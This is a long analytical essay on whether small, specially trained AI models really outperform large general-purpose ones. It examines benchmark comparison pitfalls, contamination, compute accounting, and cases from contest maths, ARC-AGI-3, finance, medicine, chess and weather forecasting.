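Some of the boldest claims for small models come from contest mathematics, where the problems are hard but a program can check the final answers. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that rStar-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 90.0% on the MATH benchmark and outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepScaleR's developers also claimed that their 1.5-billion-parameter model surpassed o1-preview. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that VibeThinker-1.5B, developed for under $8,000, beat DeepSeek R1 on the 2025 AIME. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks that model's 3-billion-parameter successor alongside DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

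Several choices in how researchers set up a comparison can create or exaggerate a result like these.

### An old or poorly prompted large model

A small model's lead can depend on which version of the large model it is compared with. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4%. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 scored 60.8%, and the later DeepSeek V3.2 scored 78.3%. Both DeepSeek models have 671 billion parameters, but VibeThinker-3B is about 16 points ahead of the first and about 2 points behind the second.

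A poor prompt can also lower a large model's performance. In the tool-selection study by Zhou and colleagues, Llama-4-Maverick succeeded about three times as often with its best prompting method as with the procedure designed for the small models.

The prompt can account for much of what looks like a gain from training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, when the prompt used Qwen's official chat template, which formats a question as a turn in a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4% improvement for the same model on the same test from only replacing the default prompt with a "spurious" one.

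A model trained on a task has already learned the expected format, while a model without that training has to work it out from the prompt. Researchers therefore need to write the second model's prompt with some care before they can attribute a difference in scores to ability.

### Unequal attempts and noisy scores

The number of attempts allowed per problem can change the size of one model's lead over another or reverse it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepScaleR with the model its developers started from. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR was 9.0 points ahead with one attempt per problem but only 0.2 points ahead with ten.

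VibeThinker-3B's highest scores use 32 attempts. The model extracts five key claims from each of its solutions and judges whether each claim is correct. Each solution then gets a weighted vote for its final answer:

weight = (share of the five claims accepted)⁵

A solution with all five claims accepted has a weight of 1, and one with four accepted has a weight of 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The final answer is the one with the highest total weight. On HMMT 2025, a university-run contest for high-school students, this procedure raised the small model's score from 89.3% to 95.4%, moving it from just behind DeepSeek V3.2 (90.2%) to well ahead.

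Xu and colleagues took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards, which probably didn't use a similar procedure. Writing 32 solutions with a 3B model takes about 2.6 times as much arithmetic as writing one of the same length with a model that has DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, not counting the arithmetic the small model needs to check its claims. rStar-Math also used extra inference compute to search through many partial solutions, with a second model scoring the steps.

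Chance also affects scores, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 different random seeds, which determine the tokens a model samples. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

### A limit on answer length

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues compared their trained models with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and limited every response to 1,024 tokens. The trained model had 4 billion parameters for the text tasks and 7 billion for the visual ones. These are the percentages of correct answers:

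| Task | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 17.5 | 63.3 | 53.7 | 77.7 |
| Algebra | 43.2 | 90.4 | 84.0 | 94.8 |
| Visual, quantities | 24.8 | 37.2 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Visual, spatial | 24.1 | 32.5 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| Visual, positions | 28.7 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 8.6 |

The visual questions have four options each, so random guessing would score about 25%. Both frontier models scored lower than that on all three visual tasks. They probably failed to give a valid answer to most questions, because even a model that is bad at visual puzzles would usually score near chance if it always chose an option. The most likely reason is that they ran out of tokens.

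The small models had trained under the same limit, so they had learned to finish in time. One task was to measure 3 litres using jugs that hold 10, 11 and 11 litres. The untrained 4B model found the shortest solution, which takes ten moves, but kept rechecking it until it reached the limit without giving an answer. After training on jug problems, it answered with that solution. By the end of all the training, its reasoning on this problem had shrunk from 1,631 characters to 780.

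The algorithmic scores therefore measure both whether a model can solve the problem and whether it can finish within the 1,024-token limit. Without scores at a higher limit, it isn't clear how much of the trained model's ten-point lead over Claude would remain. GPT-5.5 won on both kinds of text task despite the limit. The comparison is useful to someone who is restricted to 1,024 tokens per answer, but it is weak evidence that the small model reasons better than Claude.

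A generous token limit can favour a small model. Xu and colleagues discarded all solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens for the second stage of VibeThinker-3B's fine-tuning, and let the model use up to its maximum number of tokens in testing. It would probably have finished very few problems with only 1,024 tokens.

### Test problems close to the training data

Luo and colleagues used the same generators to produce the training and test problems for the text tasks, so the small model was tested on new problems of types it had already practiced. One of the ten algorithmic tasks was to simplify strings of symbols according to a set of rules. Before training on these tasks, the 4B model solved none of 64 such problems, even with 16 attempts at each. After training, a version of the model solved 36% of them on the first attempt.

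Luo and colleagues tested how far such gains might carry over by measuring whether a training step on one task moves the model's parameters in a direction that helps with another. They scored similarity from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), and the average was 0.345 among the algorithmic tasks but −0.01 between algorithmic and algebra tasks. Good results on one family of tasks are therefore weak evidence of good results on another, even when both involve step-by-step reasoning.

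A small model may be tested on data very similar to its training data, as in a marketing claim from the data company Snowflake. In Snowflake's *1.7B > 235B* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to turn conversations between doctors and patients into structured notes beats a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without that training. The 235B model had written all 19,939 conversations in the dataset. The test used 4,028 held-out samples, apparently from the same dataset, so it probably contained no real consultations.

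The small model was also trained with a reward similar to the final scoring. During training, it could earn one point for correct formatting and up to four from an 8-billion-parameter judge model. A language model also judged the final outputs, so if the two judges had similar preferences, the small model had already been trained to meet them. Snowflake acknowledges that another judge could give different scores and makes no claim about true clinical quality. The result shows that training taught the small model to meet a particular standard, but it doesn't support the post's broader statement that the "bigger-is-better assumption is wrong for enterprise AI".

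### Contamination in contest mathematics

Test problems can also be in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) looked for it by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same contests, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known. Large models were also affected, so contamination doesn't always favour the smaller model.

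Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation directly. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked how often the models reproduced the rest word for word:

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only part of the question. This matters for claims about small models because many of those models start from Qwen models, including DeepScaleR, which descends from the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Math. rStar-Math's score of 90.0% should be read with similar caution, since MATH-500 is a sample of the benchmark rStar-Math was tested on.

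Contamination may also explain why random rewards can improve a model's test score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4. Almost three-quarters of the gain was therefore possible without any information about which answers were right. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama model, random rewards had little effect or harmed performance.

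Random rewards can strengthen what a model already tends to do because GRPO, the training algorithm, limits how much each update changes a token's probability, in this case to 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so only the lower limit can take effect. On average, this makes likely tokens even more likely.

Researchers disagree about which tendencies matter. *Spurious Rewards* points to habits learned in pretraining, such as working through problems in code. The share of answers that did this rose from about 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Wu and colleagues argue that the training mainly brings out memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorisation.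 *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards using training data thought to be new to Qwen2.5-Math, and finds that they mainly change how varied the model's outputs are.

To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. These problems also differ from contest mathematics in other ways, so the experiment doesn't completely separate memory from useful habits. Under either explanation, though, a higher MATH-500 score after training is poor evidence of a new ability.

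### What survives on newer problems

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many small models using the same software, the best settings for each model and ten random seeds. They included AIME 2025 as a newer and harder test. The table gives average scores, in per cent, before and after training:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
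| FastCuRL, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 |
| LIMR, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |
| OpenThinker2, 7B | Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 12.3 → 53.0 | 7.3 → 41.0 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but nothing on AIME 2025. Some of this could be because the newer test is harder, but Hochlehnert and colleagues see it as a sign of overfitting. Of the models trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5B starting point, only DeepScaleR made clear gains across the benchmarks. Its training added about eight points on each exam, but the study didn't include o1-preview, so the results don't test the claim that DeepScaleR surpassed that model. The largest gains came from fine-tuning on solutions written by larger models.

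VibeThinker-3B provides stronger evidence that a small model can do well on new problems. Xu and colleagues tested it on 32 programming problems from LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, shortly before their June report. It made four attempts at each problem, and 123 of the 128 programs passed every hidden test, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 124 for Gemini 3 Flash and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Because the problems were so recent, memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. The sample of 32 problems is small, and the other models may not have used their best settings, but a 3B model does seem able to match some much larger ones at contest programming.

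This ability doesn't extend to questions that need a lot of knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the small model's limited room for knowledge.

### Compute left out of the account

VibeThinker-1.5B's cost of under $8,000 probably covers only the extra training given to an existing model, not that model's pretraining. By the usual formula, pretraining a model of that size on just 1 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about 6,250 hours, which would cost $12,500 at $2 an hour. Developers usually pretrain on many trillions of tokens, so the actual pretraining probably cost much more.

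The teacher's compute is harder to count, because running a large model takes far less compute than training it. Snowflake's teacher has 22 billion active parameters. If each training conversation was about 2,000 tokens long, generating all 19,939 took roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Pretraining the teacher on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than two million times as much. The smaller figure applies to a company that can download the teacher, and the larger one to a developer that would have to build it.

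Unsuccessful experiments also add to the total compute. One training run by Luo and colleagues took about 15 hours on eight GPUs, or roughly 118 GPU-hours. They compared eight training methods on five sequences of tasks, which makes 40 runs and about 4,700 GPU-hours if all the methods took equally long. One method lowered the 4B model's score on the algorithmic tasks from 17.5% to 5.6%. Anyone who reuses the best method can skip these experiments, but the compute used to discover it includes them.

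### Tasks chosen after the results

If developers run many tests, they can publish the favourable ones. When a small model and a large one are equally good, each has about an even chance of winning any one test, so the small model has a 99.6% chance of winning at least one of eight. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that OpenThinker2 did much better than its predecessor on the AIME but worse on benchmarks that its developers' announcement had left out. On MATH-500, for instance, it scored 81.6%, compared with its predecessor's 88.3%.

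Highlighting one result from a full table can have a similar effect. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues give VibeThinker-3B's score of 94.3% on AIME 2026 and describe the model as matching or exceeding systems such as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 91.7%. The 2.6-point lead amounts to less than one problem. AIME 2026 is also the only one of their five mathematics tests on which the small model beat Gemini 3 Pro without the 32-attempt procedure. They do publish all the scores, so readers can check this.

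Noeri, which sells specialised AI systems, tested them on eight uses, including law, finance and healthcare. Its paper *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) says that they outperform Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the company's own charts, they lead clearly on five of the eight benchmarks. On the other three, they tie with Claude at reading medical records, trail GPT-6.2 Sol by 0.1 points on drug discovery, and score 80.0% on biology research, compared with 81.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

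Even the clear wins don't isolate the effect of training. On PRBench, a finance and law benchmark, Noeri's system scored 66.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 40.2%. But the open-weight model that Noeri started from already scored 48.7%, so about a third of the lead existed before specialisation. Noeri then improved the data, the harness and the model together, so the final score doesn't show how much each contributed.

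### When an untrained large model is a fair opponent

Comparing a trained small model with an untrained large one is the right test for someone choosing between products they can use today, even if it may seem unfair. A buyer may be unable to retrain a proprietary model, or may have no reason to pay for it. A cheaper version of Noeri's system scored 57.4% on PRBench at about 2 cents per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% at 52 cents. That difference matters to a law firm even if training could have improved Claude.

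A fair comparison uses options the buyer could realistically choose. The large model should be a current version with a good prompt and any tools or extra attempts the buyer could afford. The cost of the small model should include collecting examples, training and later updates. Each model should also have settings that suit it, such as the adjustable threshold that let Airbnb's classifier balance false alarms against missed violations.

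To find out whether training can substitute for size, researchers need to give the small and large models the same training, as Lin and colleagues did with their 8B and 32B provers.

### What a sound comparison reports

- **Models:** the exact version, release date and reasoning setting of each one, including the strongest model available at the time.
- **Prompts:** the full text, and how much work went into improving the prompt for each model.
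- **Inference:** the number of attempts, the tools, the length limit and the share of answers that each model failed to finish.
- **Test data:** where the problems came from, how closely they resemble the training data, and scores on problems newer than all the models.
- **Uncertainty:** the average and spread of repeated runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small tests such as the AIME.
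- **Costs:** the compute for the base model, the teacher and unsuccessful runs, listed separately from the final training run, along with the cost of labelling.
- **Selection:** every test the researchers ran, and whether they chose the tests before seeing the results.
- **Equal training:** the large model's score after the same training, or a clear statement that it had none.

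## Do general-purpose models overtake the specialists?

A specialised model's lead over general-purpose models may not last. In 2025, Goedel-Prover-V2 and the Tiny Recursive Model outscored much larger models. By 2026, general-purpose models were far ahead of both, though they used a harness for the proofs. If this is the usual pattern, a specialised model is worth training only if it recovers its cost before a general-purpose one catches up.

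### What "The Bitter Lesson" argues

"The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, makes the best-known case that general methods beat specialized ones. Sutton finds the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method overtakes the program by using far more computing power. The two methods that Sutton says keep improving as computing gets cheaper are learning and search, which tries out many possibilities.

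Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues against writing human knowledge into programs, not against training on a single task. Some of the systems that best support its argument used general methods but were extremely narrow. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess, and Sutton attributes its win to massive search. AlphaGo Zero learned only Go.

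Training a small model repeatedly against a verifier is also a general method that improves with compute. Hand-written rules for choosing among the model's answers are closer to the kind of method Sutton expects to fall behind. Many specialised systems use both, so when a system falls behind, the reason could be its training, its hand-built parts or both.

### A specialist at the programming olympiad

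OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) comes close to separating these parts. It compares o1, a general-purpose reasoning model, with o1-ioi, a version specialised for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and with o3, the general-purpose successor to o1.

To make o1-ioi, OpenAI first continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing what to submit, because the contest allows only 50 submissions per problem:

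1. They split each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote code to generate 256 random test inputs per subtask. Programs that gave identical outputs on all of them went into the same cluster.
3. A formula scored each cluster, using a learned estimate of program quality and the number of failed tests. The engineers tuned its weights on earlier olympiads.
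4. The system submitted the top program from the top cluster for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest.

OpenAI measured the effect of each part in simulated contests from the website CodeForces, which rates competitors on a scale like the one used in chess:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
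| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The extra training added 134 points and the selection procedure added 407, so about three-quarters of the specialist's gain came from choosing among its programs. Most of the gain from selection came from simply filtering out programs that failed tests.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the hand-built selection procedure, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. The model could already write enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the procedure didn't select them all.

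o3 scored 396 with the normal 50 submissions. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem from the full problem statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most inference compute. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of the fast one. This replaced the clustering and ranking that the engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

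The result fits Sutton's argument about hand-built knowledge. It is weaker evidence against specialised training, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, probably including a lot of programming. The comparison doesn't include a version of o3 with extra olympiad training, so it can't show whether such training would still have helped.

### Games without instructions

The lead has changed faster on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, rules or goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

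The benchmark's paper, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines a score based on how few actions the player needs:

level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)²

The human baseline comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions.

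In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a preview competition with three hidden games. Stochastic Goose, an agent from the research lab Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%. Its four-layer neural network was trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, so the agent could concentrate on those. The runner-up built a map of the game states it had reached. Both agents searched widely enough to win some levels by chance.

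The full benchmark is much harder to beat this way. ARC Prize aimed for levels that a random player would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, and the scoring squares the ratio of actions, which heavily penalises exploration. According to MLST, a podcast that Tufa Labs sponsors, Stochastic Goose's approach collapsed once the organisers added efficiency scoring and unseen games. The specialist therefore lost its lead because the test changed, not because a general-purpose model beat it at the original games.

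General-purpose models also did very badly at first. When the full benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%.

Tufa Labs changed its approach for the 2026 competition, in which each entry runs offline on one GPU for at most nine hours. Its new system, The Duck, won the June milestone prize with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight general-purpose model. A light harness turns the game into Python variables, and the model writes code, takes an action and looks at the result. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse.

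The Duck was still far from solving the benchmark. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that it scored 1.21% on the hidden games and that a later open-weight agent, Sarbloh, scored 16.53%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 7.78% as the best verified frontier score in July. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

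| 2026 | System | Score | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | The Duck, with Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.2% | One GPU, nine hours |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| November | Sarbloh, with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 16.5% | One GPU, nine hours |
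| December | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 81.2% | – |
| December | Tufa Labs' winning entry | 72.6% | One GPU, nine hours |

Commercial models and competition entries play different hidden games, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

### What the harness and the cost leave open

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from setups that differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness. These features aren't specific to ARC-AGI-3. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the same features improved GPT-5.6 Sol's performance.

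Other harnesses are more specialised. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program that predicts how each game will respond, and correct the program when a prediction failed. This raised the model's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. Zeng and colleagues used a similar method with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and reached 99%. They used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which favours their system. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones, and developers can study them while building a harness.

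A harness that works on one game may not help with another. In ARC Prize's tests, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded from such results that frontier models can perceive the grids well enough but lack the right strategy.

Banwait disagrees. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing the first level of a game when it was given the grid as raw numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with an image of the same grid, and 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. The human baseline was about 10. Banwait ran each condition only once, but the difference is large. Because of these results, Sarbloh includes hand-built software that identifies objects and their positions. Sarbloh's lead over The Duck doesn't show whether such tools help, because Sarbloh also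 uses a much larger base model.

The cost comparison is also unresolved. The adapter run cost about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. At $2 an hour, nine hours on one GPU would cost a competition entrant $18 for the entire set, about a thousandth of the cost of the Astra run. These figures exclude development costs. Nobody has shown how well a frontier model would play on an $18 budget, or how much an open-weight system would improve with $18,000.

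The cheap systems have also moved from small networks trained only for these games to general-purpose models. Frieder's entry scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the general-purpose model that Sarbloh also uses. Frieder's entry trains no weights on the test games and learns about each one through its notes and saved scripts. One submission, however, switched after six hours to weights from earlier reinforcement learning. By December, the leading cheap systems could combine a general-purpose model with a specialised harness and some specialised training.

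### Finance and medicine

In finance, the best-known specialist to fall behind is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on a roughly even mix of general text and financial documents. GPT-4 came out the same month, and in later comparisons it was better at judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions about company accounts.

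GPT-4, a larger general-purpose model, was trained with about 100 times as much compute as BloombergGPT, by outside estimates. It evidently gained more from that compute than BloombergGPT did from its financial text, much of which came from the public web. But GPT-4 might have done even better if it had also been trained on Bloomberg's documents, so the result doesn't show that financial training was useless.

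A general-purpose model also overtook a specialist in medicine. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model fine-tuned for medical questions, scored 86.5% in 2023 on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. Later that year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 reached 90.2% without fine-tuning when they put similar solved questions in each prompt and combined several answers. GPT-4 still used labelled medical examples, but in its prompts rather than for training.

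*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared two commercial tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general-purpose models did better on 1,000 items drawn from MedQA and HealthBench, which grades answers to realistic health questions.

Those benchmarks mostly reward broad knowledge and complete, clear answers. A doctor may choose a clinical tool for other reasons, such as reliable references to current guidelines. The tools may also run on general-purpose models, in which case the comparison tests how a company has adapted a model more than it tests specialised training.

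### Chess, weather and proteins

Chess engines have kept their lead. Stockfish, the strongest, had a rating above 3,700 in spring 2025, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The Elo rating system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(opponent's lead in rating points ÷ 400))

With a rating gap of 818 points, the human would score about 0.9 points in 100 games. This is only a rough estimate, because engines and people mostly play in separate rating pools.

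*When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), republished by O'Reilly, contrasts the chess engine Stockfish with ChatGPT and its competitors, which often made illegal moves after only a few turns. Most of a language model's parameters and training compute go towards abilities that don't help it play chess. Newer models probably play better, but it is simpler for an agent that can run software to use Stockfish.

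This exception is consistent with "The Bitter Lesson". Stockfish searches millions of positions a second and uses a small neural network to evaluate them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and beat the 2017 version of Stockfish. Both rely on general methods and devote all their computing power to the game.

In weather forecasting, the format of the data also favours specialists. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, has about 37 million parameters. It divides the globe into a grid of 721 by 1,440 points and predicts 227 values at each, such as temperature and wind speed at different heights. Each step of the forecast covers six hours:

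721 × 1,440 × 227 ≈ 236 million numbers

To write out a ten-day GraphCast weather forecast, a language model would need at least one token per number, or about 9.4 billion tokens for the forecast's 40 steps. GraphCast produces the whole forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures.

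Protein structure is a similar case. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's breakthrough model from 2020, has roughly 90 million parameters. Its main input is a chain of amino acids, which biologists can write as a string of letters, but its output is the three-dimensional position of each atom. It learned from experimentally determined structures, and its architecture reflects the geometry of the problem.

General-purpose models can be useful in these fields without replacing the specialists, by deciding when to run one, preparing its input and interpreting the result. The same division of labour works for ordinary office tasks. Rosenblat gives the example of Docling, a family of open-source models starting at 258 million parameters, which extracts text from PDFs so that an expensive language model doesn't have to process the original files.

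### Why leads close

Developers can give a general-purpose model the same narrow training that a specialist gets. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a model can generate, solve and check millions of its own practice puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of puzzle in a test. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it.

A general-purpose model that overtakes a specialist may itself have had extensive specialised training. The paper even claims that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". When a small and a large model get the same training, the large one usually does better, so a specialist may lose its lead once a large developer trains for the same task.

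Building verifiers and collecting data for such training is expensive, so ARC Prize expects developers to start with fields where the investment is likely to pay off. A specialist may keep its lead in a small market simply because no large developer has a reason to compete.

General-purpose models also learn techniques that began in harnesses. ARC Prize gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It began as a way of prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built extended reasoning into o1. Checking programs against slower ones was also a hand-built procedure before o3 learned to do it.

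Base models also improve. A specialised model is limited by the base model it was trained from, and a newer general-purpose model may outperform it even without training on the task. The specialist's developer can repeat the training on a newer base model, but the gain may be smaller, as it was when Hackenburg and colleagues applied their persuasion reward model to models that developers had already post-trained.

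### What keeps a lead open

Private data give the most lasting advantage when they record decisions that outsiders cannot infer. Airbnb's labels show how the company applies its own policy to difficult cases, but much of BloombergGPT's financial text was available to other developers or resembled what they already had.

Cost and speed can matter even after a general-purpose model becomes more accurate. Airbnb's response-time limit, for example, would rule out a slow model however accurate it was. Companies can also calculate how long a specialist has to stay useful:

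months to break even = cost of specialising ÷ monthly saving

If collecting labels and training a model costs $60,000 and saves $10,000 a month, the project pays for itself in six months. If a frontier model becomes more accurate after a year, the project will already have saved $60,000 more than it cost.

Running one's own model also gives more control. Rosenblat points out that a developer can restrict the output to valid answers, such as legal chess moves, and inspect the probability of every token. Commercial services often don't allow this. But general-purpose models make more sense for a young company that is still working out what it needs.

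Control and low cost are no longer unique to specialised models. Compressed versions of general-purpose models such as Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b fit on one consumer GPU, and Rosenblat notes that Qwen sometimes outranks the leading models of a few months earlier. A company deciding whether to train a specialist now has to compare it with these small general-purpose models as well as with frontier models.

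## Does specialised training spread capabilities or leave them with the largest developers?

When a small, cheaply trained model does a job as well as a frontier model, many organisations can have that capability themselves. Otherwise, the few companies with frontier models decide who can use the capability and at what price. Specialised training is one way for small developers to catch up. They also benefit, as all developers do, from cheaper hardware and better training methods.

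### When a fixed budget catches up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (July 2025) that developers with small budgets could eventually come close to the frontier even without specialising. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a limited budget. The paper compares a developer that always spends the same amount on training, such as $1,000, with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both get more effective compute from each dollar every year, because GPUs improve and researchers find more efficient methods. Effective compute is the amount of training arithmetic, adjusted for those better methods.

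In general pretraining, loss falls as a power of effective compute C:

loss = A × C⁻ᵃ + L₀

A and a are constants. L₀ is the loss that no training can remove. It is the same for both developers, so their losses differ only in the first term.

Suppose that the exponent a is 0.154 and that the two developers start level. Effective compute then grows 3-fold a year on the fixed budget and 12-fold a year on the growing one. If the removable loss starts at 1, the gap after t years is

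gap = 3⁻⁰·¹⁵⁴ᵗ − 12⁻⁰·¹⁵⁴ᵗ

| Years | Growing budget's lead in effective compute | Removable loss, fixed budget | Removable loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 256 times | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1 million times | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 1 trillion times | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The large developer's advantage peaks just before the fourth year. After ten years, the large developer has a million times as much effective compute as the small one, but its advantage is no bigger than after one year. By then, the large developer has almost no removable loss left, while the small developer is still improving.

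Gundlach and colleagues use growth rates of about 3.9 and 14 and an exponent of 0.155, which put the peak a little earlier, at about 3.3 years. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap in their model keeps growing for about ten years. These years are counted from when the small budget was last enough for a frontier model, which for $1,000 was around 2017.

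People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold each year. A model ten times larger has usually been trained with about 100 times as much compute, because developers increase the training data along with the parameters. Eventually the user can afford to run the best model available.

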